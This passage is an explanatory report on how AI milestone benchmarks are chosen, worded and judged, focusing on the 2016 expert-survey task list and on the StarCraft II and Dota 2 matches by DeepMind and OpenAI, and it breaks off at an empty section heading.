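# Milestone benchmarks for AI: choosing, running and judging concrete tests such as winning at StarCraft II and Dota 2

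## What an AI milestone is, and how StarCraft II and Dota 2 are played

An AI milestone is a specified task that AI systems either have or have not achieved by a given date. Examples are beating the best human players of StarCraft II, a fast strategy video game, and folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant. Forecasters list milestones, ask experts when AI will achieve each one, and years later compare the answers with what happened. A forecast about a StarCraft match can be clearly proved wrong this way, but a forecast about "human-level AI" may never be settled.

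Setting a milestone such as "beat the best players" takes a good deal of work on details, because someone has to decide which players, under what rules and over how many games.

### Milestones, scores and vague goals

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, define a milestone challenge as one specific problem that a program must solve in a specific environment under specified constraints. They reserve "benchmark" for a set of test cases that measure different aspects of a program. Most people use "benchmark" for any standard test, and in that sense the important distinction is whether the test gives a yes-or-no result or a number.

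A scored benchmark consists of a dataset, a task and a metric, which is usually a single score, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of such tests. One example is ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that people solve easily, which François Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private problems, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). That score ranks the entry against others but doesn't show whether a goal has been met. To turn ARC-AGI into a milestone, somebody has to set a threshold, such as 85%, and keep to it. A milestone records less information than a score, because a program that loses narrowly to a champion and one that can barely play both count as "not achieved".

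Scores also depend on how they are measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as an observation that varies with the version of the test, the prompting, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. One of its cases is the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR estimates for AI systems, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a system completes half the time. METR revised this test, and seven systems have results on both versions. Where one system had twice the horizon of another on the old version, it tended to have about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one (the 95% interval runs from just over 2 to 2.6). A trend line that runs across the revision will therefore bend partly because the test changed. Milestones have the same problem, since a publisher can change a game and organisers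 can change the terms of a match, but people tend to argue openly about whether the task is still the same.

"Human-level AI" is harder to use than either, because nobody has settled what would count as reaching it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) observes that people differ so much in education, culture and tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. The goal is more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. The problem became visible in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that both sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general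 intelligence.

Careful wording does not always make a milestone testable. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine learning researchers to predict something like human-level AI, which they defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey had asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2017 definition is clearer and much more demanding, but no one could run it as a test because no one has a list of every task.

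### The 2016 list

The same survey produced the main list of milestones discussed in this report. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began collecting tasks in the spring of 2016. In a post of 30 March, Grace (2016) asked readers for concrete things "that AI can't do yet" but might do before surpassing people at everything. The post said that beating a top Go player in a five-game match had been a good example "until recently". Earlier that month, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol at the board game. Commenters' suggestions included speech that a trained ear could not tell from a voice actor's, and a novel that becomes a bestseller. Tasks very close to both appear in the final list. The survey team also interviewed machine learning researchers while drafting its questions.

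Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. Each respondent who reached the questions on narrow tasks saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, and every task received at least 24 answers. Some respondents gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

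AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counts a task as "feasible" once a leading, well-funded lab would need under a year to get an AI to do it, whether or not any lab decides to try. A task can therefore become feasible before anyone does it. For somebody who later checks the forecasts, a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is little evidence that it isn't.

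The tasks themselves appeared in December 2016 as AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016). They fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind of task | Number | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 9 | Translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation |
| Vision | 3 | Recognise a new object, such as a platypus, after one labelled picture |
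| Games | 8 | Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen |
| Robotics | 3 | Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions |
| Mathematics, programming and science | 5 | Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest |
| Music and writing | 4 | Compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 |

Grace (2017) called the milestones "32 narrow, relatively well defined tasks", though some are defined more precisely than others. The Putnam competition publishes its results, so the standard is easy to look up. The telephone-banking task requires a service that annoys customers no more than human operators do, and testing that would take a study. Dota 2 is not on the list; OpenAI chose it independently later in 2016.

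### How games became yardsticks

*AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) recounts that computer scientists were writing game-playing programs before artificial intelligence was a recognised field, to find out whether a computer could do something that seemed to need intelligence. Chess became the usual test. *Learning to Play* (2026) repeats an old comparison of chess and Go with *Drosophila*, the fruit fly geneticists used in their experiments. Programs beat the best human players at checkers first, in 1994 according to *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020). In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in front of the world's press. Go is much harder than chess to play by brute-force search, and AlphaGo's win did not come until 2016. Once programs had won at the hardest of the famous board games, researchers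 wanted something harder, and interest in video games jumped. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), the tests on StarCraft and Dota 2 drew more press coverage and attention from players than any other video-game tests.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a Y Combinator podcast, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), that his team wanted to solve a hard game before it knew which one. He said that games push algorithms to their limits, and that when you have solved one you know for sure that you have: "It's very binary testable." The game's own software declares the winner, so no researcher has to grade anything. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) add in *StarCraft II* that outsiders designed these games to be difficult and interesting for people, so the researchers cannot have tuned the challenge to suit their own methods.

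Brockman's phrase fits a single game better than it fits a milestone. Testing whether an AI can "beat the best players at least half the time" requires a series of games, and the yes-or-no result depends on which opponents are chosen.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time strategy game, so both sides act continuously instead of taking turns. The most popular competitive format is one-on-one. Each player starts with a handful of workers, which gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. The player spends these on buildings, which produce more workers, soldiers and better technology. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour, and tournament players often play a match of five games.

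At the end of a game, the victory screen also shows a score that adds up resources, upgrades, units and buildings. This score is only partly correlated with winning, and Vinyals and colleagues treat the win, tie or loss as the result that matters.

Before the game starts, each player picks one of three "races", which have entirely different units. The Terrans are human colonists with varied machinery. The Zerg are a swarm of creatures that, according to Blizzard, use no technology and grow their weapons and buildings instead. The Protoss are an ancient people with advanced technology and psychic powers. Professionals tend to specialise in one race, so a formidable Zerg player may be weaker, though still very good, with the Protoss.

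Players see only the areas of the map near their own units. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so players have to send out a unit to see what the opponent is building, which is called scouting. A human player's screen also shows only one part of the map at a time, so the player has to move the view, called the camera, to see what is happening elsewhere.

Hidden information makes the choice of strategy risky. A player who spends the first minerals on extra workers will have the larger economy later, but an opponent who bought soldiers instead can attack before then. A player who builds defences early survives that attack, but falls behind an opponent who buys workers and is not attacked. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the laboratory's StarCraft II program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

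Execution matters as much as planning. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that an outnumbered army can often win if its player controls it better. Players have to do this while also running a base, scouting and choosing technology, so they must divide their attention. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives. Most people manage between 30 and 300, roughly in line with their skill, and professionals often spike above 500. APM does not distinguish a precise click in battle from a key held down to repeat one order.

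### Dota 2

In Dota 2, which Valve Corporation released in 2013, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a structure called the ancient, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's program OpenAI Five.

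A StarCraft player commands hundreds of units, while a Dota 2 player mostly controls one, a "hero" with abilities that no other hero has. Small soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march steadily from both sides towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Heroes collect gold from creeps, buy items with it and improve their abilities, so a hero who collects a lot of gold early on is much stronger half an hour later.

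In Dota 2, players select their heroes before the map loads, and this choice is part of the contest. The regular game offered 117 heroes when OpenAI was training its program. The heroes allowed in a match are called its hero pool, and a smaller pool leaves fewer combinations to prepare for.

As in StarCraft, each team sees only what lies near its own units and buildings, and teammates share what they see. When several enemy heroes drop out of view, the team has to judge whether they are collecting gold or preparing an ambush. Players therefore need to control one hero quickly, guess well what the other team is doing, and cooperate, since all five have to decide together within seconds whether to fight or leave.

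### API, self-play, patch, ladder and rating

An application programming interface (API) lets software play a game without a screen or mouse. The StarCraft II API lets a program start a game, read its state as data, send commands and review recordings of earlier games. Valve released an interface for Dota 2 bots in December 2016.

In self-play, a system learns by playing copies of itself. The program observes the state of the game, acts, receives a number that reflects how well it is doing, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains that self-play can go in circles, where version A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, without the system ever getting better overall. Keeping older versions as opponents helps prevent this. OpenAI Five played older versions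 of itself in 20% of its training games.

A patch is a publisher's update to the game's rules, units, heroes or maps. People switch to the new version at once, so a program must also play that version to compete against them.

A ladder is a game's public ranking system, which pairs players of similar strength. Blizzard's StarCraft II ladder sorts players into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster.

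The ladder does this with a rating, a number estimated from wins and losses and used to predict who will beat whom. Blizzard's is called MMR, for match making rating; OpenAI used one called TrueSkill, and chess players use Elo. On the Elo scale, the expected score of player A against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Because a rating is a score on a scale, it can show progress while the milestone is still out of reach. Brockman told Y Combinator that his team kept the TrueSkill of its best bot on the office wall.

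## Choosing the tasks and writing them down

A list of milestones needs tasks worth forecasting, each worded so that people can agree years later on whether an AI has done it. AI Impacts published its aims and a first draft of its tasks in March 2016, and the final list shows how much a few changed words can matter.

### The five aims of the 2016 list

Grace (2016), in *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (a "bleg" is a blog post that begs for help), set out five aims and thirteen draft tasks. Grace wanted the tasks to come from across the subfields of AI and to range from those AI can nearly do to very hard ones. They should be close to fairly narrow projects, which are easier to think about. A 5 km race for two-legged robots qualifies, but an interpretive dance-off would need too broad a mixture of skills. The tasks should also relate to specific hard technical problems, such as learning from a single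 example, and to large changes in the world, such as machines replacing all drivers.

These aims conflict. Researchers mostly start projects they think they can finish, so a list that stays close to existing projects will lean towards near-term tasks, as the 2016 list did. Grace reported in 2017 that the median respondent thought 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not to be achieved within ten years, depending on how the survey framed the question. Only four tasks fell outside ten years under both framings: translating a new language from one parallel text, finding and proving publishable theorems, doing well in the Putnam competition and writing a bestseller.

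Large changes in the world rarely depend on one narrow project. Whether machines replace all drivers depends on laws, insurance and prices as well as software. AI Impacts used separate questions to ask when machines could do the whole job of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson or an AI researcher. Phone banking is about as close to a whole job as any task on the list, and it is one of the harder ones to test. Recognising a platypus after seeing one picture is easy to test but would change very little by itself.

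Linking a task to a technical problem also means guessing how somebody will solve the task. One of Grace's examples of such a problem was hierarchical planning, in which a system breaks a long task into smaller goals. OpenAI expected to need a learning method of that kind when it took up Dota 2. After its program beat the world champions, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the improvement it had needed was scale, so the win was not evidence of progress on hierarchical planning.

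A task tied closely to current projects can also become dated. In one task, a system must learn to sort long lists of numbers "the way Neural GPUs can do for addition". Neural GPUs were a network design from 2015, so the comparison helped researchers in 2016, but anyone checking the task a decade later has to look it up.

### What a milestone has to state

A complete milestone specifies the task, the opponent or other standard to meet, the system's inputs and required outputs, how much training it may have, the number of trials, who judges and the deadline. The 2016 tasks include only some of these. For example, none gives a number of trials, and the dates came from the survey's questions.

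AI Impacts tightened several tasks between the draft and the final list:

| Draft, March 2016 | Final list | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best 5 km runner over rough terrain | Beat the fastest runners through city streets with a bipedal robot body | Excludes wheels and four legs, but makes the ground easier |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Do so with non-specialised robotics hardware | Excludes a machine built only for LEGO |
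| Recognise a new object after about 10 examples | Do so after one labelled image | Harder |
| Transcribe accented speech in a quiet place | Do so in a noisy place | Harder |
| Prove theorems that journals would publish | Prove theorems that top journals would publish, and come up with them too | Harder, and nobody may hand the system a statement to prove |

The choice of opponent can move the date of a milestone by years. A StarCraft II question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, was answered with the date 24 January 2019. Another question on the site, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), was about stronger opponents and closed with no such win by 30 November 2023.

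The amount of training allowed matters most in the Go task. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so the task on the list is to beat the best players after "training only on as many games" as they have played. AI Impacts notes that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 Lee had played in his life. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 17.6 years for the task with this limit, compared with 6 years for StarCraft.

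Some task descriptions also specify inputs and outputs. The list lets the human expert use the internet when competing with an AI at answering factual questions. For a pop song, the AI must produce a complete audio file, so sheet music would not count.

Some tasks need a human judge. One task on the list is to produce a recording that "an expert listener" can't tell from a voice actor's, but the list has no rule for choosing the listener. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, included such a rule in one of the forecasts he published in January 2017, which was that somebody would achieve something "really impressive" in transfer learning, the reuse of skills from one task in another. One way to settle it was for seven out of ten experts, chosen by someone other than Brundage, to agree that this had happened.

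Brundage also gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, but admitted not knowing the best metric, "as there are many ways such a match could occur". The forecast has a deadline and a probability, but people could still argue about whether it came true.

A stunt may also satisfy a loosely worded milestone. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of odd prose by a program called Racter, and people bought it mainly because a computer had written it. "An AI publishes a book" would therefore have been a useless milestone in 2016. The 2016 list requires a novel or story "good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list. This wording excludes a book that sells only as a novelty, but it also means that nobody can tell whether the milestone has been met by looking at the best-seller list.

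### How the StarCraft task changed

Grace's draft described a StarCraft program that could beat the top human players "with a human-like limit on moves per second". AI Impacts dropped that limit from the final task, which is to beat the best StarCraft II players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen".

The draft doesn't specify whether the game is the original StarCraft of 1998 or the sequel, or how often the system has to win. It also gives no number for "human-like". Professionals make more than 300 actions per minute (about five a second), according to Scientific American, but they go much faster in bursts. Capping the average rate would therefore produce a quite different opponent from capping the rate in any single second.

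Either cap would stop a program from winning through the volume of its commands. The draft still allows the program to read the game's data directly, see the whole visible map at once and aim every click perfectly. Korzekwa warns that action counts leave out mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, and control of the camera.

Under the final wording, a program works from video, so it has to find its units in the picture and move the camera, as a person does. The wording doesn't limit speed or aim, so a program that watches the screen and gives 3,000 perfectly aimed orders a minute could pass it but fail the draft. A program that reads the data feed but keeps to 300 actions per minute could fail the final version even if it passed the draft.

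Winning half the time means matching the best players, but the text leaves unclear how many players count as "the best" and whether the system has to break even against each of them or only overall. The text also includes a description of StarCraft II's long-term strategy, such as preparing hidden attacks, but doesn't require the system to use it, so a program that won every game with the same crude early attack would pass.

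Even the condition on video has a gap, because "given a video" does not mean "given only a video". The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has "only" in the task's short label but not in its full description. The survey repeated all 32 tasks with minor edits, whether or not the researchers thought AI had already done them. Keeping an imperfect wording has an advantage here, because changes in the answers then reflect changes in opinion.

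### What "feasible" adds

In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a feasible task is one that a top lab could implement in under a year if it chose to. Respondents also saw the instruction "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

AI Impacts gave respondents no reason for this clause, but a parallel instruction in the questions on human-level AI, "Think feasibility, not adoption", suggests one. The clause limits the forecast to what is technically possible. Without it, a forecast about laundry folding could mix a guess about whether anybody can build the robot with a guess about whether any lab will bother, and nobody could tell which was behind an answer of "thirty years".

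Respondents may not follow a question's wording. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but it didn't reach the same chance for all occupations until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that some people took the question on occupations to be about adoption, despite its wording.

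The clause also shifts the dates a checker should use. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) treats a task as feasible once a public model is less than a year away from passing it. The paper came out six and a half years after the survey, so it covers only forecasts for the first five and a half years.

### Later advice

In *Concrete AI Timelines*, the blogger vluzko, like Grace, wants the tasks to cover many subfields and a wide spread of dates, but does not require links to technical problems or large changes in the world. Instead, vluzko asks for concrete metrics, ideally from existing benchmarks, and fixed resolution dates. The questions should run from three months to ten years, so that forecasters build up a track record before the long ones fall due. The sample questions still need work. For example, vluzko leaves X unspecified in a question about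 when the best system will pass X% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Existing benchmarks make results easy to check, but they are often proxies for some other ability. A person who passes the bar exam can probably learn to practise law, but a program may pass because it was trained on a huge amount of legal text and still be unable to keep track of a client's case.

Milestones based on real work avoid this problem. For example, an AI could be given a random sample of open bug reports from public software projects, and pass if the projects' maintainers accept a set share of its fixes. But once AI can fix the easy bugs, people will use it to fix them, and later samples will contain only hard ones. The benchmark is safer for a forecaster who mainly wants a clear answer by a fixed date.

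Newer lists also have to specify how much human help is allowed. All seven tasks that the 2023 survey added exclude further human input. One is to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". By contrast, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from more than 330 specialists, asked when AI would "help solve" a Millennium problem, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A proof produced jointly by a mathematician and an AI would meet LEAP's wording but not the survey's.

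Another LEAP question shows what can go wrong when a panel is the judge. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of recent AI progress. The institute's report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that progress would be rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why a forecast about a panel differs from a forecast about the world. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

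The institute corrected its report but defended asking about the panel, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. That is a fair point, and titotal's proposal to ask for both the direct probability and the scorable one addresses it.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) want questions that are unambiguous to settle, difficult, consequential and diverse, as well as accurate rulings. Their AI system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after checks for quality and duplicates. A human forecaster then researched 100 of these and found three that nobody could settle. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the figures. The team estimates that about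 4% of its questions need annulling, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. These questions ran for about three months at most, so a ten-year milestone needs a backup source even more.

### A full specification for Dota 2

"Beat a top Dota 2 team" leaves nearly everything open. A full version might read as follows, where The International is Valve's annual world championship:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
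| Task | One AI system controls all five heroes and wins a match under the rules of the latest International, with every hero and item those rules allow, on the public version of the game that day. |
| Opponent | A team that a named ranking site puts in its top three 30 days before the match, with its usual five players. |
| Inputs and outputs | The system may use an API, but may read only what a human player on its side could see. It reacts to events after at least 200 milliseconds. |
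| Draft and sides | Each side picks its own heroes. A coin toss decides who picks first, and another decides the sides of the map. |
| Training | Any amount and any method. The developer freezes the system before the first game. |
| Trials | The first side to win six games wins the match. The developer announces the match 30 days ahead and may try once a year. |
| Judge | The game's software decides each game. A referee whom both sides accept beforehand checks the other terms from recordings. If the ranking site has closed, the top four teams at the latest International qualify as opponents. |
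| Deadline | The last game ends by 31 December 2028. If no qualifying win has taken place by then, the milestone counts as not achieved. |

The task clause is strict because OpenAI's own matches used a reduced game. In June 2018, OpenAI aimed to beat top professionals "subject only to a limited set of heroes" (OpenAI, 2018). Its published rules for a match that August allowed 18 heroes, banned some items and all summoned units, and made the couriers that carry items invulnerable. The 2019 match used 17 heroes. Two teams can pick about 4.9 million pairs of line-ups from 17 heroes, and about 22 quadrillion from the 117 then in the regular game.

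"Top" needs a definition because titles and ratings can disagree. OpenAI's opponents in April 2019, OG, were the reigning world champions, but Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking site ranked them 11th. Playing at The International isn't enough either. paiN Gaming, which beat OpenAI Five there in 2018, had gone out early in the group stage.

WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI save humanity* reports that a third party chose the heroes at that event to make the match even. This tests how well a team plays but not how well it picks heroes, so the specification leaves the draft to the two sides. The 200-millisecond reaction time is the one OpenAI adopted for August 2018, up from 80 milliseconds. Requiring the system to work from a picture of the screen would make this a different and harder milestone.

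The milestone doesn't limit training, even though OpenAI Five had accumulated about 45,000 years of self-play by 2019. A limit would make it a test of how fast a system learns, like the Go task. Freezing the system stops the developer from fixing a weakness between games, while the human team can still look for one.

Luck matters less in a long match. A system that wins 30% of its games has about a 22% chance of winning a best-of-three match, but about an 8% chance of reaching six wins first. Announcing matches in advance prevents a developer from publicising only the ones that went well. Before the OG match, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both beaten good professionals in private but lost their live matches against professionals.

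OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG would fail this specification on the hero pool, the opponent's ranking and the number of games. The same result would count as a success if the specification defined "top team" as the reigning champions and allowed a pool of 17 heroes.

The ruling would be much harder to make if the task used the survey's word "feasible" instead of a deadline. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and its program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones, which was too low for a professional match. OpenAI thought the remaining problems were solvable but retired the program as a competitor, so whether it could have handled every hero within a year is a matter of opinion.

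## Choosing a game: players, access and complexity

A developer choosing a game for a milestone like the Dota 2 match above may have to rule out some games for lack of technical access before considering their difficulty. OpenAI chose its game in November 2016. Greg Brockman told Y Combinator that the team worked down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play video games.

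League of Legends, published by Riot Games, was at the top. It closely resembles Dota 2, but it didn't run on Linux and had no API, so OpenAI dropped it. Brockman thought small practical matters like these were in many ways the biggest barrier to AI progress.

Dota 2 was the first game on the list that had everything the team wanted. It ran on Linux, its fans had already written software for reading replays (recordings of finished games), and it had a built-in interface for programs in the Lua language. Valve had intended this interface for people modifying the game, but OpenAI expected to be able to build bots with it. Valve's separate API for bots came out in mid-December, which Brockman called a coincidence. Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* adds that the team also looked through the games on Steam, Valve's online store.

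Linux and an API matter because a learning program needs an enormous amount of practice. By June 2018 OpenAI was training on 128,000 processor cores, and computing clusters of that size generally run Linux. Without an API, every copy of the game would have to render its screen for the program to read, and OpenAI estimated that the rendering alone would take thousands of graphics processors.

Dota 2 still took some work to connect. The game files were about 17 gigabytes, but OpenAI's system accepted pieces of at most five. Steam would run offline for only two weeks at a time, and Valve kept issuing patches. Brockman automated the downloads, then built a link that sent the game's state to OpenAI's programs at every tick of the game clock.

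A program that plays by looking at a screen avoids part of this problem. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged the best League of Legends team to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, in 2026. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, and would react and click at human speed. Sheep Esports (2025) reports that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted and that a co-founder of Riot replied "Let's Discuss". A camera replaces the API during a match but doesn't help a system that has to practise on thousands of machines first, though Musk said that Grok 5 was designed to learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

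### Why DeepMind chose StarCraft II

DeepMind got its access from the publisher, Blizzard, and announced their partnership on 4 November 2016, the same month that OpenAI was going through Twitch's list. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, wrote that a program would need memory, long-range planning and the ability to change its plans. A player who scouts the enemy base, for example, has to remember for a long time what was there. Even "build a new base over there" breaks down into mouse clicks, camera movements and decisions about resources. Vinyals hoped that the skills would transfer to real tasks, because StarCraft has some of the messiness of the real world.

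In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues, a group that included Blizzard staff, gave further reasons for choosing StarCraft II. Professionals had played the two StarCraft games for about two decades, so beating the best of them was a meaningful and measurable goal. The goal was also distant, since even amateurs could beat the best existing StarCraft bots. Researchers' existing tools for the original game let a program command each unit separately. The new tools for StarCraft II imitated the controls that people use, and Blizzard supported them on Linux.

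*DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, the August 2017 announcement of these tools, reported that DeepMind's programs did well on "mini-games" such as collecting minerals but couldn't win a single full game against the easiest built-in opponent. StarCraft II has ten levels of built-in opponent, and the top three cheat with extra resources or extra vision. A developer can use these levels to measure progress long before a program is ready to play professionals.

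In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman gave a related reason for choosing a real-time game. Chess and Go players have time to think before each move, and a computer can use that time to search possible continuations. Dota 2 has no pauses, so a program needs something closer to instinct.

Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the best games for research are those that nobody can master without inventing new techniques. Irpan thought both StarCraft and Dota 2 qualified. This criterion is hard to use because people have to apply it before they know what will work, and Dota 2 later proved easier than it looked.

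### What a large player base provides

Popular games have stronger champions, ratings that cover every level of skill, large collections of replays, and an audience that understands what a program has done.

In spring 2018, for example, OpenAI tested its program against five teams with known ratings. The best team of OpenAI employees had a rating of about 2,500, at the 46th percentile of Dota 2 players. An amateur team that trained together was at the 93rd percentile, and a semi-professional team was at the 99th, a rank that would mean little in a game with only a few hundred players. The 15 May version of the program won one game and lost one against the employee team. The 6 June version beat that team easily and won two of its first three games against each of the two strongest teams.

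Replays give a program examples to learn from. Brockman said that about 1.5 million Dota 2 replays were available for download, but that Valve deleted them after two weeks. OpenAI at first saved all of them, at about two terabytes a day, and then kept only those of the most expert players. It used the replays to train a bot to imitate people. The bot learned "creep blocking", in which a hero zigzags in front of friendly creeps to slow them down, but it sometimes zigzagged when no creeps were around. OpenAI Five later learned without any human games.

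DeepMind relied on replays much more, because AlphaStar learned from human games before it began self-play. About 20 million StarCraft II games are publicly available, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which proposes a test for programs that learn only from recordings. Restricting the data to a few versions of the game leaves nearly five million, and from these the researchers kept only games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. Similar cuts would have left little data for a less popular game.

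Korzekwa notes that a game's popularity also increases the number of people who understand intuitively how hard it is for a computer. That understanding is strongest among people who play. In *Off The Beaten Lane*, Cook, Summerville and Colton (2017) call Dota 2 a game about exceptions and special cases, and warn that outsiders need a lot of knowledge to see what is interesting about it. Professional teams bring "drafting bibles" to tournaments, with pages of notes on which heroes to pick against which opponents. Someone who has never played would have trouble judging whether a program drafted well, while many people know what it means to beat the world chess champion.

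### The best of ten thousand and the best of ten million

A game with more players should have a better champion, even if its average player is no better. If you draw 100 million people and 50,000 people from the same distribution of ability, the top ten of the larger group will on average be much better. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* describes how Charness and Gerchak applied this argument to chess. They proposed that the much larger number of men who play could explain why the best men outperform the best women, without any difference in ability between the sexes.

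Suppose that skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the expected value of any position in a ranking. For the best of n players it reduces to

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here x is a skill level in standard deviations from the mean, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. For a player at level x to be the best, the other n − 1 players must all be below x, which happens with probability Φ(x)^(n−1). Any of the n players could be the best, so the formula has an n in front. The integral has to be evaluated numerically, and Gwern compares several methods and some quick approximations.

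The best of 10,000 players is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 million is about 5.3. Each tenfold increase in players adds roughly half a standard deviation, slightly less each time.

Chess ratings show what such a gap might mean. *Playing off the curve* reports that the German chess federation's database has over 124,000 players, with an average rating of 1387 and a standard deviation of 389. On that scale, the gap between the two champions would be about 560 points, and the Elo formula would give the champion of the larger group an expected score of about 96% against the other.

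The same database suggests that the example exaggerates. If German ratings were normally distributed, the best of 124,000 players should be rated around 3,110, about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The highest rating in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, which covers the same records, is 2,813, about 3.7 standard deviations above. Because a normal distribution fits the highest ratings poorly, the calculation is better evidence that the larger group will have the better champion than of the size of the gap between the champions.

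It also assumes that both groups are on the same scale. This makes sense if they play the same game, but you can only compare a StarCraft champion with a chess champion by how far each stands above other players of their own game.

The two groups must also practise equally hard and have the same incentives to do so. A game with 10 million casual players and no professionals could have a weaker champion than a game with 10,000 people who train all day. Prize money affects how much people practise and who takes up the game. According to Cook and colleagues, the prize pool of The International rose from $1.6 million in 2011 to more than $18 million in 2015. The age of the game matters too. People have studied chess and Go for many centuries, while Brockman said in 2018 that nobody believed they fully understood Dota.

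OpenAI probably gave up little by choosing Dota 2, the less popular game. Riot's founders said in 2016 that more than 100 million people played League of Legends every month (Huddleston, 2016, *The World's Most Popular Online Videogame Now Has 100 Million Players*). MCV's *League of Legends has over 100 million monthly players* put Dota 2 at about 13 million. Under the same assumptions, having almost eight times as many players raises the expected champion's skill by only about a third of a standard deviation. Dota 2's much larger prizes could easily have made up for that.

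### Game trees and why they mislead

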